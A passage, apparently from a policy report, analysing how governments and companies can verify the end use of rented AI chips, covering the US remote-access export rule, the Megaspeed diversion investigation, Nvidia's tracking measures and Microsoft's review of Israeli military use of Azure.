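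Capacity also differs from total computation because the threshold does not depend on how long the chips are used. Read literally, the rule requires a licence to give a Chinese company 800 H100s for four hours, which at 40 per cent utilisation yields about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP. It does not require one for 750 H100s for a year, which at the same utilisation yields about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, some 2,000 times as much.

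A customer could also rent 750 H100s from each of four unconnected operators. If the customer's software joined the four clusters for one training run, the sites might count as linked, but each operator would see only its own quarter of the run. Training across distant sites is slower and more awkward than training in one building, which is an obstacle for the largest models but not for a customer training a separate smaller model at each site.

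Still, it makes sense to regulate capacity, because an operator always knows how many chips it has allotted to a tenant, and BIS can check the number against an invoice. The operator doesn't have to look at code or data, or distinguish training from running a finished model, as the data-centre programme would have required. BIS wants to restrict both activities anyway, because either can support military and intelligence work.

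The limit also covers much harmless computing. A Chinese drug company with 1,000 H100s in Japan would exceed it, and the data centre would need a licence to train a protein model for a cancer laboratory. BIS considers the purpose when it reviews the application, and has to decide whether to believe what the laboratory says. Only one purpose exempts a data centre from applying for a licence.

### The exemption for recommenders

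A data centre needs no licence for capacity used only for "commercial recommender systems", but the exporter must notify BIS that it is relying on the exemption. The definition Holland & Knight quote requires that a tool be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest goods, services or content to users, based on their behaviour, their past purchases or the features of the items. WilmerHale add that systems designed or used to generate new content do not qualify. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reports that systems incorporating AI models capable of generating content are also excluded.

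The outcome for the Chinese retailer with 1,000 H100s depends on this definition, which combines claims about how the system was built, everything the system does, and what its components can do.

Classic recommenders are easy to recognise. The system stores a list of numbers for each shopper and each product. Training adjusts these numbers so that shoppers end up close to the products they tend to buy. When a shopper opens the site, one program selects a few hundred candidates from a catalogue of millions, and a second ranks them. This kind of model cannot write a sentence, and its memory traffic looks unusual because it repeatedly reads small pieces of very large tables.

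Newer recommenders are closer to language models in design and arithmetic. Engineers at Meta and at the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, for example, have built systems that treat each click or purchase in a user's history like a word in a text and learn to predict the next one. Such a system generates only the code number of an existing video, so it probably still counts as organising existing content. From outside, however, its training run may be hard to distinguish from the front company's.

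Many companies also use a language model inside the recommender to convert product descriptions and reviews into numbers that the ranking program can use. If a component's ability to generate content is enough to disqualify the system, the retailer would lose the exemption by using such a model, even though shoppers never see any text it generates. The retailer would also lose the exemption by running a shopping assistant on the same rented chips to answer customers' questions.

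This strictness has an advantage for verification. Whether a model can write text is a fact about the model that an inspector can test in a minute, while nobody can test an intention. But the inspector needs access to the model, and a data centre normally has none. The available evidence is therefore spread among several parties:

| Evidence | What would support the claim | What would count against it | Who has it |
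|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Clicks, purchases, product details | Large collections of text, code or images | Retailer |
| Output of the model | Scores or code numbers for items in the catalogue | Sentences, program code, pictures | Retailer |
| Timing of the work | Frequent updates as new purchases come in | One long run, followed by a large outgoing file | Data centre |
| Traffic with the shop | Many small requests, most of them at shopping hours | Hardly any contact with the shop | Data centre, in part |
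| Size of the business | Enough shoppers to justify the order | A small shop with thousands of GPUs | Public accounts |

None of the data centre's evidence is conclusive. A retailer may train its first model for weeks before any shopper uses it, and a dishonest tenant could fake requests from a web shop. Together, though, these signs would make a crude lie hard to maintain. The retailer could make its claim much stronger by letting an outside engineer examine the code, a sample of the data and the finished model under a confidentiality agreement. The exemption requires the exporter to file a report with BIS, but the exporter knows about the retailer only through the data centre.

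"Exclusively used" is the hardest part to establish, because observing the chips rank shoes for a thousand hours does not reveal what they did in the next hour. A single other use would disprove the claim, but someone has to be watching when it happens. Suppose the retailer's chips serve shoppers by day and train a language model for someone else for eight hours every night. After 90 nights, they would have spent 720 hours on training, as long as the front company's whole order. The invoice would be the same as an honest retailer's. The chips would be busier at night than a shop needs, but updating a recommender at night would look similar.

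BIS's reason for the exemption, that recommenders are less of a threat to national security, is plausible for systems that recommend shoes but less so for social media, which BIS also gives as an example. The Future of Free Speech's *Recommendation System Explainer* (2025) describes recommenders as central to what people see and engage with online, and BIS lists weaponised disinformation among the dangers of advanced AI. A video platform that promotes one political message and demotes another is ranking and filtering content for its users. If a government has asked for that ranking, whether the system is still "commercial" depends on the platform's relations with that government, and the training data and the model could both look ordinary.

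### Does the law allow it?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS regulate exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. Renting out a computer involves none of these in the ordinary sense, and for years BIS agreed. WilmerHale quotes BIS's earlier advice that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR" (Export Administration Regulations), because the provider does not send the user anything.

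The Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring cloud access under export control, seemed to confirm a gap in the existing rules. Its sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, told Congress that controls on physical exports do not apply to remote access, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. Li (2026), in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in January 2026. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* says it would extend BIS's authority to foreign persons who use controlled items over the internet. That could also close the gap for data centres in the United States, because export law already treats equipment there as subject to its rules.

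BIS supported the bill, which has not become law and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Opponents of the November rule can therefore ask why BIS wanted Congress to give it a power that it now says it has. The government could reply that the rule still regulates chips. Exporters have long needed a licence if they know that a buyer will put a chip to a forbidden use, and the government could argue that renting the chip to a Chinese company can be such a use, just as building it into a missile can.

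This reply is convincing for new sales but weaker for chips that have been in Malaysia for two years, because the supposed transfer consists of giving a new tenant a password. The law firm WilmerHale considers it unclear whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule. A court could therefore uphold the duty on sellers and strike down the duty on operators who change tenants. The rule would then depend on what tenants were planning when the chips were sold.

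A second dispute is about how the rules applied in the past. Section 744.23 restricts exports of advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or parent in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced this wording in a rule that took effect on 17 November 2023. The Bureau now says the control "is not, and has never been" limited to shipments that a Chinese company receives, and also covers chips for a data centre where such a company is the main remote user. Companies that supplied such data centres should report themselves.

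National Law Review regards this as making the ban retroactive, since the 2023 rule did not expressly mention computing services. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's statements about earlier data centres "significant but contestable". Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) is consistent with these views, as it presented similar wording, "to or for any company", as a way to stop Chinese firms from getting chips through foreign subsidiaries and branches.

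BIS's reading makes sense where a Chinese company arranged for somebody to buy the chips and build the data centre around its order, because those chips were "for" that company in the ordinary sense. It makes less sense for a cloud company whose largest tenant's share happened to grow from 45 to 55 per cent. The cloud company could have read BIS's own advice that computing services were not covered and concluded in good faith that it was complying.

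The self-disclosure request puts an operator with a Chinese tenant in a difficult position. If the operator reports the tenant, it may be admitting it violated a rule that a court could later read differently, but if it stays silent, it risks a heavier penalty should the government's reading prevail. This could also make it harder to establish how Chinese companies used rented chips between 2023 and 2026, because operators hold the invoices and customer files and now have a legal reason to be careful about showing them to anyone.

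### Government, industry and China

The US government presents the rule as closing a loophole. BIS (2026) said the rule brings the protection of remote access into line with existing controls on physical shipments. In the same statement, BIS described the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for an agency to say about its own regulation. WilmerHale interprets this as a sign of disagreement within the government, and President Trump acknowledged tension between the Treasury and the Commerce Department over restrictions on Megaspeed.

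The chip sellers' trade association, SIA (2025), had complained that the AI Diffusion Rule controlled mainstream products "regardless of use case or cluster size". The November rule partly meets that objection with a threshold and the recommender exemption, but it also makes sellers newly liable for failing to ask about people they have never dealt with. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as key subjects for the industry's comments, which BIS accepts until 19 January 2027.

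Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advise data-centre operators to work out which customers and contracts the rule affects, who has to apply for a licence, and how much revenue they would lose if they had to interrupt a service. American-owned operators are not exempt from section 744.24. An operator that cannot get a licence by February has to choose between keeping its Chinese customers and keeping its future supply of American chips.

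The Chinese foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and promised measures to protect China's interests. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in an interview for *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026) that Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia's chips and that Chinese manufacturers have not kept up with demand, though this could start to change in 2027. If those developers switch to domestic chips, the customer checks in the November rule will no longer apply to them, because no American seller will be able to ask who is using the machines.

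## Megaspeed: what inspections of AI chips in Southeast Asia could establish

Megaspeed International, which was under US investigation when BIS announced its rule on remote access, is registered in Singapore. It buys Nvidia chips, installs them in other firms' data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia, and rents out the computing power. According to Shilov, in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, it began in 2023 as an offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors. Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman unrelated to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, took a controlling stake that year and left in August 2025.

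Thairath Online, citing a Bloomberg investigation, reports that Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips, about 136,000 units, between its founding and November 2025. The figures come from Malaysian and Indonesian customs data. More than half were Blackwell chips, which require a US licence to ship to China. Megaspeed's main customer was Alibaba, the Chinese internet group. Swanson (2026) writes in *The most glaring contradiction in Jensen Huang’s testimony* that Alibaba was also Megaspeed's main financial backer, and that Nvidia's sales team appears to have introduced Alice Huang to Alibaba in 2022.

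American officials and legislators have raised suspicions that some of Megaspeed's AI chips were smuggled from Southeast Asia to China, and that customers in China used others that stayed in place. An inspector would have to locate the chips to test the first suspicion. The second depends on who logged in to the chips and who paid to use them, which an inspector could find out without entering the building.

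ServerNews' *Bridge Data Centres выгнала из своих ЦОД сингапурское ИИ-неооблако Megaspeed* reports that Megaspeed denies smuggling chips or renting computing power to Chinese companies. However, The New York Times and the Financial Times have named Alibaba as its largest customer. The Commerce and Justice Departments announced no charges against the company when they described their investigation in November 2026.

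### The checks, in order

The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after its monitoring for diverted chips turned up suspicious activity. That September, a BIS official visited Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia. According to *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic summary of The New York Times's reporting, the Americans were worried because Nvidia equipment was still in its original boxes and could easily have been sent elsewhere after the inspection. They also suspected that some chips had already gone to China, but had no conclusive evidence. They passed their concerns to Singapore, Malaysia and Nvidia.

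Nvidia relied partly on its distributors for customer checks. It asked the server makers Dell and Super Micro to check that customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they had bought, according to a December 2024 report in The Information that Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) cites.

Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) relays the two departments' account of what happened next. In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean police carried out an "end-use check" at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. NDTV's *Months Before Nvidia Row, US Urged Indonesia To Raid Megaspeed Unit* (2026) reports that Singapore's home affairs ministry calls the June visit a "shipment verification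 check". The two names suggest checks of different things, since a shipment can arrive as declared and still be used for an undeclared purpose. The visit presumably took place in Singapore, where the police had authority, while the data centres were in Malaysia and Indonesia.

Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in the same month. Neither department gave the reason, and Jensen Huang later told Congress that he did not know why. According to a New York Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, received large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight more months, either from Nvidia or through other firms. Nvidia replied that the Commerce Department had allowed it to ship to Megaspeed.

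In October 2025 Nvidia said that it had fully vetted Megaspeed, visited its facilities several times and confirmed that no chips were going to China. In November it said that the GPUs were "where they are supposed to be". A month later Bloomberg reported that Nvidia's teams had seen only a few thousand Blackwell GPUs in Megaspeed's data centres, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeeds Nvidia imports far exceed usage data stoking China diversion concerns*. An Nvidia official said that the company had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but would not say whether the stored chips accounted for the rest of Megaspeed's imports.

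In early 2026, Indonesian police searched Megaspeed's local subsidiary at the request of the FBI. An unnamed Indonesian official told The Straits Times that the officers found no GPUs, only server racks that seemed never to have been unpacked (*Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*, 2026). The official also alleged that most of Megaspeed's Nvidia hardware had probably gone to Indonesia and that much of it had then been moved to China, possibly by private jet. The empty racks are a second-hand observation, whereas the claim about the jet is one anonymous person's account of what investigators believe.

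Singapore is investigating possible false declarations about servers that left for Malaysia and may have travelled further, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. The question in Malaysia is narrower, namely whether Speedmatrix re-exported American AI chips without a permit. Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI* reports that Speedmatrix needed no permit to import AI chips, but that re-exporting American ones has required a permit since July 2025, and that the trade ministry said it had never granted Speedmatrix one. If American chips left Malaysia under Speedmatrix's name after the requirement began, customs officers can show an offence without establishing who used them.

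In late November 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and its subsidiaries to the Entity List, so suppliers need a US licence to sell them American technology. Freedom Bunker's *Toxic Tenant* (2026) quotes the department's stated reason, a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips. The department can judge that such a risk exists without proving that any chip went missing.

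| Check | Question | Evidence | What it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS visit, Malaysia, September 2024 | Are the purchased chips here and in use? | What the official saw, including sealed boxes | Some chips were present but idle that day |
| BIS and Singaporean police, June 2025 | Did the goods arrive, and is the buyer using them as declared? | An on-site check and an interview; no published results | Whatever Megaspeed's chief executive said, on the record |
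| Nvidia's visits, 2025 | Are the chips where they should be? | Viewing of data centres and warehouses; no published totals | The chips that the teams saw had not left |
| Indonesian police, early 2026 | Where are the chips that Megaspeed bought? | Unused racks, no GPUs | The chips were not at that site on that day |

None of these checks, as far as anyone has described them, asked what the chips were computing.

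### What a chip count needs

Jensen Huang told Bloomberg in October 2026 that Nvidia had "counted every one" of the chips at Megaspeed. Five weeks later he told two House committees under oath that he did not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to the company, as CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* reports. A chief executive may well not remember such a number. But a count of the chips on site is evidence against smuggling only if someone compares it with the number delivered, and Nvidia has not published that comparison.

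To make the comparison, an inspector starts with every chip the company received, then subtracts those it has installed, stored, returned or lawfully resold. Any chips left over are missing. For Megaspeed, the customs data imply more than 68,000 Blackwell chips. If Nvidia's teams saw 5,000 of them in data centres, a generous reading of "a few thousand", the warehouses had to hold at least 63,000 to account for the rest. The list of deliveries is hard to compile because Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, which then resell them in finished machines. This is presumably why Commerce asked about indirect sales.

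Serial numbers keep the count honest. Without them, a company could show the same 5,000 chips in Johor on Monday and in Jakarta on Friday, or borrow a neighbour's racks for an afternoon. They also make a full count unnecessary. Suppose that 5 per cent of the 136,000 chips are missing. An inspector picks 60 serial numbers at random from the sellers' records and asks to see those 60 chips. The chance that at least one of them is among the missing is

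1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

This works only if the inspector chooses the serial numbers and Megaspeed has to produce each chip promptly, wherever it is. Huang told Bloomberg in November 2025 that Nvidia had "repeatedly tested and sampled data centers" and found no diversion. Sampling buildings is a much weaker check than sampling chips, because any chips sent to China would not be in the buildings on the list.

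Electricity use provides a rough second check. A modern AI server draws about 1.5 kilowatts per GPU, so 136,000 GPUs running at once would need about 200 megawatts. The press has reported two Malaysian leases, for 68.4 megawatts from Bridge Data Centres and 18 megawatts from DayOne, which together could power fewer than 60,000 GPUs. This suggests that most of the hardware was not running under those two leases. It doesn't show that anyone smuggled the rest, since Megaspeed also rented space in Indonesia and may have had other leases, and Nvidia says that some chips were in storage. But an inspector would have had good reason to ask for the addresses of the warehouses.

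Even an accurate count of chips soon goes out of date. The boxed equipment that the BIS official saw in September 2024 could have been shipped elsewhere in October. Chips also move for innocent reasons, such as a landlord changing tenants. Bridge replaced Megaspeed with another cloud company in February 2026, and DayOne told its lenders in November that it was ending its contracts with Speedmatrix within 90 days, as Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* reports. A tenant that loses its space has to move its servers, and they then have to be inspected again at the new site. The landlords probably had sound commercial reasons, but cutting off a suspect tenant also makes its hardware harder to track.

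### A rack in Shanghai

The most specific evidence of restricted chips in China came from a loan document. Bloomberg found that the company Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged a GB300 server rack, which holds 72 Blackwell chips, as collateral for a loan of about $14 million. Engadget's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* reports that Bloomberg's reporters entered the rack's serial number into a public warranty database and learned that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese manufacturer, had built it. Gigabyte would not identify the rack's first buyer.

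Shanghai Shuoyao says that it was one of Megaspeed's service providers and that the relationship was ordinary business. Megaspeed had also used drawings of the same Shanghai data-centre project in a 2024 presentation to investors. Despite these connections, Bloomberg states that it has no evidence that Megaspeed diverted chips there. Senator Elizabeth Warren went further at a Senate hearing on 3 December, saying that Megaspeed's own chips were "reportedly popping up" in Shanghai (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). To establish that, someone would have to match a serial number in Shanghai with one on a Megaspeed invoice. Gigabyte or a distributor probably has the record, and prosecutors can demand it, though reporters can't.

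The same match would let investigators focus on one sale, which is much easier to investigate than a general suspicion about a company. It would not show who moved the rack or whether Megaspeed knew. A buyer might have resold it, or a warehouse or shipping company might have diverted it.

Trade statistics can show movement on a larger scale. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but the trade figures do not link it to Megaspeed or any other company.

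### If the chips stayed and worked for China

If an inspector had found all 136,000 chips in Malaysia and Indonesia before November 2026, with Alibaba's engineers logged in to every one, most of the industry would have regarded the business as legal, because the rules restricted chip sales but not access to chips. TechSpot quotes a Singapore-based executive who called offshore rental "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted the newest hardware while staying within the rules. Nvidia similarly defended Megaspeed in 2025 as a small commercial cloud of a kind that export law allowed.

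Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued in May that BIS could already have limited overseas rental by attaching conditions to chip export licences, but had chosen not to. It suggested several possible motives, including that rentals let the US government see what Chinese technology companies were doing. If that was one of them, the Megaspeed case is discouraging, because it suggests that the government could see little through these rentals.

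Two further facts, neither visible in a server hall, could have made the arrangement unlawful even then. The first is ownership. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent was Chinese, exporters needed a licence to send it advanced chips. Nvidia said in December 2025 that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders and that people outside China owned and ran it, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*, while US authorities were examining the same question. To settle it, they would need share registers, the source of the money behind the shares, and the terms of Alibaba's financing. Hardwareluxx's *Jensen Huang vor dem US-Kongress* mentions an agreement between Speedmatrix and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a subsidiary of Alibaba that the Commerce Department put on the Entity List together with Megaspeed. A loan contract can give a lender a good deal of control,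 though it does not automatically make the lender an owner.

The second fact is Alibaba's share of the computing power, which matters if BIS's disputed reading of its 2023 rule is right. An investigator would then have to check Megaspeed's allocation records month by month to see whether Alibaba was the main user of any site.

None of this would show what Alibaba did with the chips. The New York Times has reported that Alibaba's AI laboratory has ties to Chinese military researchers and state-owned arms makers, but the company also runs some of the world's largest online shops. The Megaspeed inquiries have mostly concerned where the chips are, which is more basic than any of the four questions about a rented chip. They have made some progress on who the customer is, largely because journalists read company filings. They have published no progress on the workload or its purpose, and neither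 has anyone else.

### How much computing power China rents

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that Chinese companies had remote access to foreign computing power equal to 1 million H100s, or about 22 per cent of a Chinese total equal to 4.6 million. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports these figures and explains that the institute added up Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud capacity, all expressed in H100s. The institute forecast that remote access would reach 2.8 million out of 8.8 million, or about 32 per cent, by the end of 2027. The forecast predates the November rule, which aims to stop that growth.

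ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates a similar rented share for November 2026, roughly a fifth. The share rises to a third, or about 1.2 million H100s, when counting only clusters large enough to train the most advanced models. The same writers had estimated in April that China rented more than a third of all its computing power. They call their current numbers illustrative, and the revision suggests how uncertain such estimates are.

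Outsiders can estimate how much computing power a building holds, but they have to guess who rents it. ChinaTalk uses Epoch AI's tracking of large data centres to examine sites whose tenants are probably Chinese. About 94 per cent of the overseas capacity that Epoch links to Chinese tenants is in three data centres in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. DayOne runs two of them and Bridge runs the third. This concentration would make inspections easier, but it also means that one wrong guess about a tenant would change the estimated total considerably.

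Smuggling may be on a similar scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate equivalent to 660,000 H100s through 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Both suspicions about Megaspeed are therefore important, and even a perfect system for locating chips would address only one of them.

### Nvidia's customer cap

In the summer of 2026, according to the Financial Times, Nvidia began telling cloud companies that at least 51 per cent of their business had to come from customers outside China. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026) reports that sales staff conveyed the rule verbally, that it applies worldwide but only to new contracts, and that Nvidia has not confirmed it. TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* reports that Nvidia has also cut the number of Asian companies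 that may buy its AI chips by more than half this year.

Nvidia's 51 per cent rule is hard to audit because it is unwritten, and the accounts differ on what the figure refers to. TechRadar describes it as a share of revenue and The Vanguard USA as a share of services. This difference can determine whether an operator complies. Suppose an operator rents 5,500 GPUs to a Chinese company at $2.00 an hour and 4,500 to European companies at $2.60. The Chinese customer brings in 48 per cent of the revenue, which is within Nvidia's cap if the cap applies to revenue, but it uses 55 per cent of the chips, which is above BIS's threshold of one half.

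Under the cap, a data centre with 10,000 H100s could also rent 4,900 of them to Chinese customers, more than six times the capacity above which the November rule requires a licence. A customer counts as Chinese only if the operator knows that it is, so the front company registered in Delaware would count as non-Chinese and lower the share of capacity that the operator reports as rented to Chinese customers.

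### What Fleet Intelligence reports

Nvidia's other measure is Fleet Intelligence, a software service for monitoring data centres that it introduced in December 2025. Cloud companies in Southeast Asia reportedly have to join it to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* explains that the operator installs a program on its own machines, and the program reports on the health, integrity and inventory of the hardware. Nvidia's announcement also listed power draw, utilisation, memory bandwidth and software settings among the readings. The software can also estimate a GPU's location from signal travel times.

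For testing the first suspicion, this is better than a yearly visit. A chip that reports from Johor every hour is probably in Johor, and if it stops reporting, Nvidia has a reason to ask why. But a chip also stops reporting when it breaks or the operator removes the program, not only when somebody packs it into a crate. The equipment that worried the BIS official in 2024 had never been unboxed and would have reported nothing. Participation is voluntary except for companies that want to become partners, and Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer who uses the software. Press accounts disagree on whether existing partners must also join.

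The program does very little to resolve the second suspicion. It identifies the machine and the operator that enrolled it, but the tenant's name is in the operator's billing system. A GPU in Johor used by Alibaba during the day and a Malaysian university at night would report the same location and owner throughout. The utilisation and memory readings might give some indication of the kind of work, but they would not reveal the client or the purpose.

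The software also depends on the cooperation of the company under suspicion and on Nvidia's willingness to act on what it sees, though Nvidia earns money from each chip it sells to such a company. BIS could reduce this dependence by requiring that the location reports also go to the government, or that an outside firm compare them with the delivery records. Either change would make a missing rack much easier to find, but BIS would still have to ask the operator who was using the remaining racks.

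## Microsoft's 2025 review of how an Israeli military unit used Azure

In 2025, Microsoft tried to find out what the Israeli Ministry of Defense was doing on Azure, its cloud platform, whereas the Megaspeed inspectors looked for chips. Journalists had reported that a military intelligence unit kept recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. The case concerns storage and ready-made AI services such as translation, not model training, but it is still informative about end use because most of the usual obstacles were missing. Microsoft ran the platform, knew who the customer was, dealt with it directly and had terms of service that prohibited the alleged use. Its security certificates, including FedRAMP's approval of its US government cloud, had no bearing on what the customer used the service for.

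### "No evidence"

In February 2025, the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military's use of commercial AI products had risen almost 200-fold after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The news agency found that the military used Azure to transcribe and translate intelligence from mass surveillance, which it could compare with the output of its own targeting systems (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025, *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war*). After employees protested, Microsoft conducted an internal review and hired an outside firm that it did not name.

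Microsoft (2025) published the result on 15 May. The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents, and found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken the terms of service. Microsoft admitted that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what happened in the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supplied.

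Both blind spots are outside Azure. Microsoft did not mention that it would also not read what the ministry stored in Azure, so the public could easily have assumed that the reviewers could see what was on Microsoft's own machines. Microsoft did not publish the outside firm's report either. According to Biesecker and colleagues, it would not say whether anyone had consulted the Israeli military. Cindy Cohn, who ran the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, welcomed the "little bit of transparency" but found the statement hard to reconcile with events on the ground.

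### What the journalists found

On 6 August 2025, the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call published a joint investigation of Unit 8200, roughly Israel's counterpart to the US National Security Agency. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* draws on internal Microsoft documents leaked to the Guardian and on 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence.

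The unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of suspects. In late 2021 its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Engineers from both sides then built a separate, customised area within Azure where the unit could keep the calls of millions of people. Sources described the goal as storing "a million calls an hour". Three Israeli intelligence sources said the unit had used the archive to plan airstrikes in Gaza, and several said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

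The leaked documents suggested that by July 2025 the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands and smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. +972 Magazine equates the Dutch portion to about 200 million hours of audio, but acknowledges that nobody could tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. The conversion implies

11,500 × 10¹² bytes ÷ (2 × 10⁸ hours × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 16,000 bytes per second

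That is a common rate for music files. Compressed phone calls can take up a tenth as much space, so the same storage could have held far more calls. It could also have held drone video and no calls at all. No one could tell from the amount of storage alone that the files were recordings of civilians. That information came from people who had worked on the project.

Microsoft replied that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians, that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, and that Nadella had attended the 2021 meeting for only ten minutes. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) said it worked with companies under legally supervised agreements and in accordance with international law. After publication, the IDF added that Microsoft had never worked with it on storing or processing data, a denial that Microsoft's billing records soon made hard to believe.

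### The second review

On 15 August, Microsoft announced a new review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with help from technical consultants. Microsoft said it was doing so because the Guardian had raised "additional and precise allegations".

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave staff the interim result on 25 September. Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers used the company's business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and chat messages. They did not open the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises customers privacy and does not read their content in this kind of investigation. The records supported "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft therefore disabled certain subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services.

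Smith did not name the unit. The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services*, citing the Guardian, reports that Microsoft privately told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had broken the company's terms by storing surveillance data.

| | First review | Second review |
|---|---|---|
| What prompted it | Press reports and staff concerns about harm in Gaza | A report naming the unit, the location, the type of data and the amount |
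| What the reviewers examined | Interviews with dozens of employees; documents | Financial statements, internal documents, emails, messages, consumption of storage and AI services |
| Customer content | Not among the listed evidence | Deliberately left unread |
| The customer's explanation | Microsoft would not say whether anyone asked | Microsoft invited the ministry to show that its use was allowed |
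| Published result | No evidence of a breach | Evidence for parts of the report |

The internal documents presumably included contracts, though Microsoft does not list them separately. Microsoft closed the matter in June 2026 with its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which left the findings unchanged. Microsoft has not published the full report or said how the ministry responded to its invitation.

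### Testing an allegation without opening the files

Smith thanked the Guardian because some of its sources were outside Microsoft and had information that the company could not access under its privacy commitments. That explanation is fair for the evidence about what the recordings contained and how the military used them. But the journalists had also spoken to Microsoft employees and read Microsoft documents, and the company could have found that evidence internally in May.

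Matching the main allegations with the records that could test them shows how far the second review got:

| Allegation | Records that could test it | What Microsoft has confirmed publicly |
|---|---|---|
| The military kept large amounts of data in the Netherlands | Storage bills by region | The ministry used storage there; no amount given |
| The military used Azure's AI on its intelligence | Consumption of AI services | The ministry used AI services, and those Microsoft supplied included language translation; nothing on what material it processed |
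| Engineers built a special area for Unit 8200 | Project files, emails, timesheets | Nothing specific |
| The files were recordings of civilians' calls | The files themselves, or what staff wrote about them | Nothing specific |
| The unit used the recordings to plan airstrikes | The military's own records | Nothing |

A precise allegation helps an investigator decide which records to check first. Covington's lawyers could ask the finance department for one customer's storage bill in one country and search particular mailboxes for messages about audio files, instead of asking whether anyone had used Azure to hurt people. The answers could also have weakened the journalists' central claim, which would have looked very weak if the ministry had stored only 50 terabytes in the Netherlands.

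The matching records made an innocent explanation less likely, though they did not prove what was in the files. Microsoft could then ask the customer for such an explanation. A company also needs less proof to suspend a service than a prosecutor needs for a conviction. The November 2026 export rule takes the same approach by presuming the worst about a data centre whose operator cannot answer questions about its tenants.

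Suppose a former employee of the front company in the earlier example tells a newspaper that the company's language model went to a Chinese arms manufacturer. The employee says the manufacturer's engineers logged in from Chengdu in March, and that the company copied the finished model out the day after training ended. The cloud provider could check the login addresses, the support requests and the volume of outgoing data for that day without reading any code or training text. If all three matched the employee's account, the provider would have good grounds to demand the company's contract with its client. Without the tip, it would have had no reason to look at this customer rather than any other with 1,000 GPUs.

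### Was the evidence unusually good?

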